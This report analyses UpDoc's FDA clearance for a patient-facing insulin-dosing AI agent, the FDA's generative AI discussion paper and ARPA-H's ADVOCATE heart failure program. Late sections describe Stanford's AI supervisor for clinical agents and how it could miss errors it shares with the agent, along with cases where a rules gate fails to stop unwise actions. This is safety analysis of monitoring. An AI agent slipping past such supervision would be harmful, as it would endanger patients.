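| Documents the intervention in the health record | No | Keeps logs that clinicians can view and export |
| Coordinates with care teams | No | Tells the patient to contact a clinician, or asks the clinician for a review |

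The cleared software can track glucose only in patients whose clinician has prescribed it and entered a plan. Searching a hospital's records for other patients whose diabetes is getting worse would be a different function.

The "follow-up test" is probably a laboratory test, since the release also mentions "facilitating lab orders", but it could be another finger-prick reading, which the cleared software can request. Oxeon, one of UpDoc's investors, lists follow-up labs and automatic documentation in the health record under the heading "What the FDA actually cleared", but the indications mention neither.

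The clinician opens UpDoc's portal from within the health record, but that doesn't mean the software writes notes into the patient's chart. The release says clinicians can "for the first time" deploy FDA-cleared agents integrated with the health record, although Allegheny's integration was still to come.

"Real-time" reasonably describes the conversation. A patient can report a low reading and get an instruction immediately, and the dose can go down the same day. Dose increases are at least three days apart, so adjustment is much faster than with quarterly appointments but not continuous.

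The clearance probably covers only insulin. Its indications begin with "medication management" for adults with type 2 diabetes, which alone could include metformin or any other diabetes drug, but every specific function that follows concerns insulin. Digital Health Insights also describes the cleared function as adjusting an insulin dose within limits that clinicians set.

Vakili gave Healthcare Innovation broader examples of what an AI agent could do, including starting or stopping a medication, but he was explaining clinical AI in general.

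### Which functions need clearance

A function outside the indications isn't necessarily illegal. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA regulates only some healthcare AI as medical devices. According to the law firm Cooley (2023), Congress removed some software from the agency's oversight in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, including administrative software, some health record functions and some decision support for professionals.

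Decision support can qualify for the exemption only if it is meant for health professionals and lets them review the reasons for a recommendation, so software that tells patients how much insulin to take doesn't qualify. Bornstein (2026) explains in *For 2026, FDA signals shifts in digital health framework* that the FDA relaxed its approach to software for professionals in January 2026. The agency no longer intends to enforce device requirements just because software offers a single recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate, the decision isn't time-critical and the software meets the other criteria.

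The same laboratory test could therefore fall on either side of the line. The following cases apply the general rules and are not FDA decisions about UpDoc:

- A clinician orders a kidney test every six months, and the software reminds staff to schedule it. This is probably administrative and needs no clearance.
- The software notices repeated low glucose, suggests a kidney test to the clinician and shows the readings behind the suggestion. This might qualify as decision support for professionals.
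- The software decides that the patient needs a kidney test and orders it without asking anyone. This is probably a device function, and the December indications don't cover it.

Automatic notes could simply record the readings and doses, or they could contain a new interpretation of the patient's condition. A plain record is less likely to need clearance.

UpDoc can combine its cleared device with unregulated functions in one platform. The release does not separate the two, but it may describe such a combination. If so, "FDA-cleared platform" is imprecise, because the clearance applies only to the device.

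UpDoc would probably need a separate clearance for its agent to start patients on a new drug or adjust one for another disease. Its change control plan allows new insulins and insulin-dosing features but doesn't mention other kinds of drugs. UpDoc also appears to expect a separate review for other diseases, since, according to Pennic, its federally funded heart failure project aims to produce an FDA-authorized agent.

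### "Cleared" does not mean "approved"

In its letter to UpDoc, the FDA cited 21 CFR 807.97, a misbranding regulation. Under this regulation, a company may announce that the FDA "cleared" its device, but it misbrands the device if it suggests that clearance means official approval or endorsement by the agency.

UpDoc's June release consistently uses "clearance" and "cleared". *FDA authorizes first Software as a Medical Device incorporating a patient-facing LLM*, a blog post by the law firm Hooper Lundy, calls what UpDoc announced an FDA "approval", then switches to "clearance" in the next paragraph.

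The release could still mislead readers by quoting Andy Conrad, a partner at UpDoc's investor Section 32, who praised the company for "developing an FDA compliant system". The clearance doesn't establish that UpDoc follows the agency's rules on quality and safety, which is what Conrad may have meant and may well be true. The FDA told UpDoc that its finding of equivalence was not a finding that the device complied with other legal requirements, such as those on manufacturing and injury reports.

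Vakili also said in the release that clinical AI should be "held to the highest standard". The 510(k) is a legitimate route for a drug dose calculator, but premarket approval is more demanding, and UpDoc obtained clearance without clinical testing.

The FDA can also consider advertising when it determines a device's intended use. If UpDoc advertised the cleared device as a tool for starting drugs, for example, the FDA could ask why the company had not submitted that function for review. No source alleges that UpDoc has done this or broken the rule on implying approval.

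### The company's case and its commentators

Vakili rejects the label "AI doctor". In a LinkedIn post quoted by Digital Health Insights, he wrote that reducing medicine to a chatbot "fundamentally misunderstands and undercuts what physicians do every day". He told Healthcare Innovation that he obtains the patient's consent and sets limits the agent may not exceed. The FDA's documents support his point about limits for insulin doses.

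This is compatible with UpDoc's definition of clinical AI, because software can take over a clinician's task, such as changing a dose, while the doctor remains responsible for the treatment. Elijah Yi of Cathay Innovation, which has invested in UpDoc, described the change more dramatically. Yi wrote that the product "is not simply software that assists a physician" and predicted that the cost of care would be that of computing instead of human labor, but also wrote that clinicians should prescribe and supervise that care.

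Outside lawyers and consultants mostly warn against reading too much into the clearance:

- McGuireWoods expects clinical AI to remain a support tool, partly because state laws restrict who may practice medicine.
- Hooper Lundy notes that the clearance doesn't create a required route for every health product with a language model.
- Innolitics says it doesn't prove that the FDA has cleared autonomous AI physicians or give UpDoc permanent exclusivity.
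- Tuan (2026), who runs the app developer Topflight Apps, calls the route real but narrow and expects that most products with language models won't be able to use it.

All four have services to sell. The law firms advise companies on healthcare regulation, Innolitics prepares FDA submissions, and Topflight builds apps, so they benefit if clients think clearance is achievable but too complicated to pursue alone. Their caution is still credible because it matches the indications. But their agreement isn't independent confirmation, since they interpret the same few public documents. Innolitics' interest is the easiest to see, because below its warning about exclusivity it tells potential customers that the "first-mover window on agentic AI devices is still open".

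## What the clearance means for more autonomous medical agents

Lawyers and consultants have concluded from UpDoc's clearance that a 510(k) may be enough for a device that has a suitable predicate and keeps its language model out of the treatment decision. Steptoe attributes the clearance to a design that kept the model away from decisions, and expects later companies to give their models a slightly larger role in the decision with each new product. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) cites UpDoc as evidence that a narrow language model function can go through a 510(k) if a clinician supervises it.

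Fixed rules alone don't qualify an agent for this route, as another company's plans show. Atman Health is building an agent for heart failure, in which the heart can't pump enough blood for the body's needs. The agent's language model reads records and talks with patients, while a separate deterministic engine makes the clinical decisions, according to *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care* (Hodson, 2026). The engine contains more than 9,000 clinical criteria and 6,900 profiles for adjusting doses.

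Atman describes at least as clear a separation between conversation and treatment as UpDoc does, but it plans to submit a De Novo application instead of a 510(k), after asking the FDA's permission for a study in patients. UpDoc needed neither because its predicate, d-Nav, already adjusted insulin for the same kind of patient, so the predicate mattered as much as the fixed rules.

### Which products could take the same route

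Other companies can now use UpDoc as a predicate. The table gives the likely route for five kinds of product. These routes are judgments based on the general rules and earlier decisions, and the FDA could decide differently on a particular product.

| Product | Likely route | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that adjusts insulin by a clinician's fixed rules | 510(k) | UpDoc or d-Nav can be the predicate |
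| Agent that adjusts blood pressure drugs by fixed rules | Uncertain | The FDA may see a new intended use |
| Agent that chooses which drug to start | De Novo, probably with clinical data | UpDoc leaves this choice to the clinician |
| Agent that diagnoses a disease from conversation | De Novo or premarket approval, with clinical data | UpDoc makes no diagnosis |
| Agent that revises its own dosing rules | Depends on the predicate | UpDoc's dosing logic must stay fixed |

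The blood pressure case is the hardest to predict. The oldest calculator in UpDoc's chain of predicates worked for any drug, so a company could argue that this group of devices isn't limited to insulin. But that calculator was for clinicians, and the later products in the chain, which instruct patients directly, cover only insulin.

The eye-disease detector IDx-DR shows what evidence the FDA has wanted for diagnostic tools in the past. The FDA authorized it through the De Novo route in 2018, after its maker had tested it in 900 patients. An agent that diagnoses patients from an open conversation would be much harder to test than IDx-DR, which looks for one disease in one type of image.

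A company whose agent revises its own rules might find a predicate outside UpDoc's chain. MODI, for example, apparently doesn't need rigid dosing parameters from a clinician. However, Smart Basal's device class requires data on clinical validity. A company that gave its software more freedom over the dose could still use a 510(k) in that class, but it would need more evidence than UpDoc submitted.

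### How much one clearance can show

The public file on UpDoc's clearance contains nothing about the language model, so a rival that cites UpDoc as its predicate would have to design its own tests for its model and ask the FDA whether they were adequate.

Even after the clearance, it is unclear whether a regulated generative AI device exists. After the FDA published a discussion paper on such devices in August 2026, MedTech Dive wrote that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, which contradicts UpDoc's announcement two months earlier. MedTech Dive may have overlooked UpDoc, whose FDA summaries don't mention generative AI.

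Individual FDA decisions can still shape policy. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the first predetermined change control plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress explicitly authorized them and the FDA issued guidance. Until then, companies had to look at which products the agency allowed to learn what it would accept. UpDoc's clearance could be the first in a similar series, but other developers have little to copy from a single decision without published reasoning about the model.

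### FDA policy on generative AI

The FDA reviewed UpDoc while its policy on generative AI was still unsettled. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, first met in November 2024 to discuss how to oversee generative AI devices throughout their time on the market. The FDA wrote in its summary for that meeting that questions remained about how to regulate such products. The committee's second meeting, in November 2025, covered digital mental health devices, according to MedTech Dive. The FDA cleared UpDoc the following month.

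In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its approach to some decision support for professionals and to some wellness products. These changes don't help an insulin agent for patients, because its users aren't professionals and treating diabetes goes beyond general wellness.

The most detailed statement so far is the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper of 18 August 2026 with 26 questions for the public. The FDA stressed that the paper is not guidance, changes no policy and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. The comment period ended on 19 October, and Covington thought formal policy could take months or years.

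#### Where an insulin agent would fall

In the paper, the FDA considers judging risk on two scales. The first ranks what the software does, from giving information to directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The second ranks how much harm could result if someone relied on a wrong output.

According to Innolitics, the FDA gives advice on adjusting basal insulin as an example of high risk, even though the software only gives information and the patient injects the insulin. A low-risk example is suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the FDA sees "directiveness" as a continuum. A company couldn't make a specific dose instruction less directive by adding "talk to your doctor".

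UpDoc's software tells the patient which dose to take, so it would probably count as directing action. It might rank higher because it changes the dose without asking the clinician each time. Its use by patients could also count against it. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that patients may need stronger protection because they are less able to recognize a wrong answer.

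UpDoc could reply that its language model only records what patients report, while fixed rules determine the dose. That is a good reason to expect fewer dosing errors, but the conversation would still need testing. Under the paper's approach, the FDA would evaluate the finished product as patients use it, not just the model or another "isolated subcomponent" (quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). A misheard glucose reading would therefore count as an error, even if the dosing code handled the wrong number correctly.

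#### What the tests might look like

The FDA compares its proposed evaluation to how doctors qualify, by passing exams and then practicing under supervision. The exam for a device would be a set of benchmarks, large collections of test cases that don't involve treating patients. Innolitics lists ten areas the benchmarks might cover. The table applies six of them to an insulin agent, with invented examples.

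| Area | Possible test for an insulin agent |
|---|---|
| Recognizing danger | A patient mentions confusion late in a long conversation |
| Staying within its task | A patient argues for five extra units |
| Handling measurements | A patient gives a reading in mmol/L, or an impossible one |
| Reliability | Patients report the same missed dose in 50 different ways |
| Performance across groups | Speakers with different accents report the same readings |
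| Acting as an agent | A connected meter stops sending data partway through a task |

UpDoc's public FDA file contains no results for its agent in any of these areas. If the FDA adopted this approach, a company with a similar product would probably have to submit more evidence about the conversation than UpDoc appears to have submitted.

The second step would confirm that the device works in realistic use. The FDA suggests five methods: running the software on past patient data, running it alongside normal care without anyone acting on its output (shadow deployment), testing it with actors as patients, having clinicians review real cases, and conducting a prospective clinical study. The FDA says not every device would need a prospective study.

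This means another insulin agent could reach the market without a trial. A company could test its fixed dosing rules with software and test the conversation with actors or recorded calls. But Covington notes that the FDA hasn't said how much evidence it would expect at each level of risk, or how those levels correspond to its three device classes.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, argues that the two steps are mostly new names for familiar testing. Lenz thinks the harder problem is that the FDA doesn't explain how a company should write requirements for a device whose outputs vary. Writing requirements is easy for UpDoc's dose calculation, since each set of inputs has one correct answer. It is harder to specify every acceptable reply to a patient who says "I feel a bit off today."

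#### Testing before or after release

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device reaches the market if the company monitors it closely afterwards. The company might repeat its benchmarks regularly, have clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for falling performance.

Innolitics strongly supports this exchange. It argues that a study before release tests one version of the software on one group of patients, and can bankrupt a small company before the product earns anything, while monitoring continues as the software and its users change. Innolitics has a financial interest because it builds testing systems for device makers, but its argument about changing software is sound.

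For insulin, the main objection is that monitoring finds an error only after a patient has been exposed to it. Monitoring could also miss a misheard reading if reviewers saw only the transcript. Monitoring would be safest if it were added to tests of the conversation before release. Lenz doubts that the FDA would make the exchange, because the agency has offered something similar in earlier guidance but, in the law firm's experience, has been reluctant to follow through.

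Monitoring also matters when the language model changes. A device maker often rents its model from another company, which may update it. The FDA asks how device makers could detect and respond to such updates, for example through contracts or technical controls. It also suggests that model developers could voluntarily give the agency confidential information about their models, which device makers could cite in their submissions. Device makers would still be responsible for testing the finished product.

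The paper has little on agents specifically. According to Covington, the FDA recognizes that systems able to plan and carry out several steps may pose special risks. The agency doesn't propose separate rules for them, but asks whether they need extra evaluation and oversight.

### The ADVOCATE program

ADVOCATE, a federal research program, will give the FDA a much harder case than UpDoc's insulin product. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) launched it in January 2026 to develop an AI agent for heart disease. ARPA-H said the agent should write and change prescriptions, support diagnoses and recommend when a person should step in.

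In September, ARPA-H chose UpDoc, Atman Health and Tempus AI to build competing agents, beginning with heart failure. The program has a budget of $62.7 million over four years, with up to $33.7 million in the first year. UpDoc can receive up to $9.2 million over 39 months, according to Pennic.

Four other institutions have separate roles:

- **Stanford University** will build a second AI system to supervise the agents.
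- **Duke University** will test the agents at five health systems and at rural sites.
- **Kaiser Permanente** will prepare to use them across 21 medical centers and more than 260 clinics.
- **The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory** will evaluate the results from outside the competing teams.

ARPA-H chose a single disease area partly because the FDA reviews devices for a defined use. Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who manages the program, said in Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents* that the FDA "cannot authorize an AI doctor" but can authorize technology that improves outcomes in heart failure. He wants the program to set a precedent, and ARPA-H may pay the FDA to speed up the work.

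Early contact with the FDA should help the teams collect the right data. But it also means one part of the health department is promoting these agents while another decides whether they are safe enough, so the outside evaluation is more important.

#### Comparison with cardiologists

UpDoc may not reach the end of the program. ARPA-H can drop teams after 12 months and again after 24. ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), the January call for proposals, sets these targets, though the final contracts could differ:

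| Measure | First stage (months 1–12) | Second stage (months 13–24) |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, treatment, reasoning and empathy | No worse than cardiologists, on synthetic data | No worse than cardiologists, with simulated patients |
| Appropriate actions, such as prescriptions | More than 85% | More than 95% |
| Appropriate decisions about urgency | More than 85% | More than 95% |
| Serious errors | Less than 5% | Less than 3% |

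"No worse" here means non-inferior, so the agent's results can fall short of the cardiologists' by no more than a set margin. The list of targets doesn't include that margin.

It also doesn't explain whether the error rate applies to each action, each conversation or each patient, which greatly affects the risk. If the agent made one treatment decision a week and 3% of its decisions contained a serious error, a patient would have about an 80% chance of at least one such error within a year (1 − 0.97⁵² ≈ 0.79). Such an agent would be far too dangerous to work alone. The 3% limit makes more sense as a condition for staying in the program, with other safeguards to catch the remaining errors.

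#### Trials before and after the FDA submission

The teams must submit their application to the FDA within 24 months of the contract award, or by around September 2028. Pennic reports that UpDoc is to run clinical trials before then under an investigational device exemption, which is FDA permission to test an unauthorized device on patients. These trials should provide the application's evidence of safety and effectiveness.

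The largest studies come in the last 15 months of the program, when health systems will randomly assign patients to an agent or to usual care. They will count hospital stays, emergency visits, deaths from heart disease and other serious events. Under ARPA-H's timetable, the FDA application comes before these results, which matter most to patients.

The FDA could wait for those results, or authorize an agent on the earlier evidence and require the company to report the later findings. The second choice would mean accepting more uncertainty before release. It would be easier to defend if the earlier trials included enough patients to detect serious harm, but ARPA-H's call for proposals sets no minimum size for those trials.

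The schedule is also tight. The outside evaluation of the nearly finished agents starts in month 21 and takes two months, which would leave a team about a month to fix any serious problems before the deadline.

#### An AI supervisor

ARPA-H wants to move beyond the current practice of having a clinician approve an AI's output before it affects treatment, and Stanford's supervisory system is supposed to make this possible. The system will check agents in three stages, each using more computing power than the last: a filter for unusual outputs, a set of rules, and an AI auditor that researches the case in depth. If the system flags an action as unsafe, it can send the case to a clinician.

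A good supervisor could greatly reduce the risk. If an agent made serious errors in 3% of its decisions and the supervisor caught 95% of them, 0.15% of decisions would still contain a serious error. But this assumes that the supervisor is just as good at catching the errors the agent is most prone to. If the agent records a blood pressure of 98 as 198 and the supervisor reads the same record, both may conclude that the patient needs more medication.

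ARPA-H requires the supervisor and the agents to be developed separately, partly to reduce this danger. It isn't publicly known whether the supervisor will have access to the original audio or to readings directly from a patient's devices. Either would help it catch recording errors.

Stanford's role also creates a possible conflict of interest, because UpDoc's founders are on the university's faculty. There is no sign that they are involved in the supervisory system. Johns Hopkins can reduce the concern by testing how often the supervisor misses errors made by each of the three agents.

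### How UpDoc's new agent differs from its insulin product

ARPA-H says UpDoc's heart failure agent keeps "conversational intelligence" separate from "clinical authority". A rules system built by clinicians will check every proposed action against approved protocols before the agent carries it out. The design resembles that of the insulin product, although the rules serve a different function there.

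| | Cleared insulin product | Planned heart failure agent |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of drug | The clinician chooses | The agent may start and change some prescriptions |
| Diagnosis | None | The agent suggests possible diagnoses |
| Language model | Talks with patients and records facts | Probably also reasons about the case and proposes actions |
| Fixed rules | Calculate the dose | Check each proposed action |
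| Evidence before the FDA's decision | No clinical testing | Comparison with cardiologists and trials in patients |

The table gives the program's general requirements for the heart failure agent because UpDoc has published few details of its own design. In its solicitation, ARPA-H asks for agents that use generative models' reasoning abilities, so the proposals in UpDoc's system most likely come from a language model. UpDoc may instead use a more limited design, as Atman does.

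In the insulin product, the rules produce one dose for a given set of readings. In the new agent, they can block an action the protocol forbids, but they don't stop any action it permits, even an unwise one.

Heart failure gives the model many more options. Patients usually need four classes of drugs, which clinicians introduce and increase gradually while checking blood pressure, kidney function and other laboratory results. Hodson reports that, in major patient registries, only about 1% of eligible patients were on target doses of at least three of these classes. The case for more frequent adjustment is therefore strong, as it is with insulin, but each adjustment is more complicated.

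Three invented cases show what a gate can and can't do:

1. The model proposes more of a drug that raises potassium, and the patient's potassium is already too high. The protocol forbids the increase, so the gate blocks it.
2. The protocol would allow an increase in either of two drugs. A cardiologist would choose the first because of the patient's dizziness, but the model proposes the second. The gate lets the action through.
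3. The patient has gained three kilograms in four days, a warning sign of fluid build-up. The model reassures the patient and proposes nothing. There is no action for the gate to check.

UpDoc could prevent the third mistake with a separate rule that alerts a clinician whenever a patient gains weight this quickly. Stanford's supervisor should also help, since ARPA-H wants it to assess the risk of doing nothing. The second mistake is the hardest to prevent with rules, because the protocol would have to rank every permitted choice for every patient. A protocol that detailed would be close to Atman's engine, which chooses the treatment itself.

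The extra freedom justifies the demand for stronger evidence. Software tests can show that a gate blocks every forbidden action, but not that the model chooses well among the permitted ones. To assess that, the evaluators have to compare its choices with cardiologists' and then see what happens to patients. John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fierce Healthcare that autonomous heart care without clear physician oversight raised serious safety concerns, because mistakes can be fatal.

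If the FDA authorizes one of these agents through the De Novo route, that decision will be a more useful precedent than UpDoc's 510(k). The agency would create a new device class and could specify the tests and safeguards required of later products in that class. Other companies could then use the agent as a predicate for a 510(k) if their products met those requirements.

### Who would pay

ADVOCATE doesn't create a way to pay for medical agents. ARPA-H hopes the randomized studies' data on costs and on how much care patients use will inform Medicare and other payers. In January, it predicted that the program would save $55 billion a year in healthcare costs if it succeeded. In September, it estimated savings of $28 billion for heart failure patients alone. ARPA-H didn't explain the calculation in either announcement, and no agent in the program has yet shown savings.

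For diabetes, a more immediate possibility is Medicare's ACCESS model, a payment experiment that was due to start in July 2026. It pays healthcare organizations to manage chronic conditions with technology and ties payment to patients' results instead of the number of visits. This could suit an agent like UpDoc's, which adjusts treatment between appointments. A clinic could pay for the software out of its ACCESS payments and would profit if patients improved with less staff time.

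FDA clearance may be less of an advantage in ACCESS than it appears. Under a related FDA pilot called TEMPO, selected companies can supply certain digital devices to ACCESS patients before the FDA has authorized them, while collecting data on how well the devices work. An uncleared rival could therefore compete with UpDoc for some of the same patients. ACCESS payments for diabetes also depend partly on HbA1c results, and UpDoc has not published these for its cleared product.
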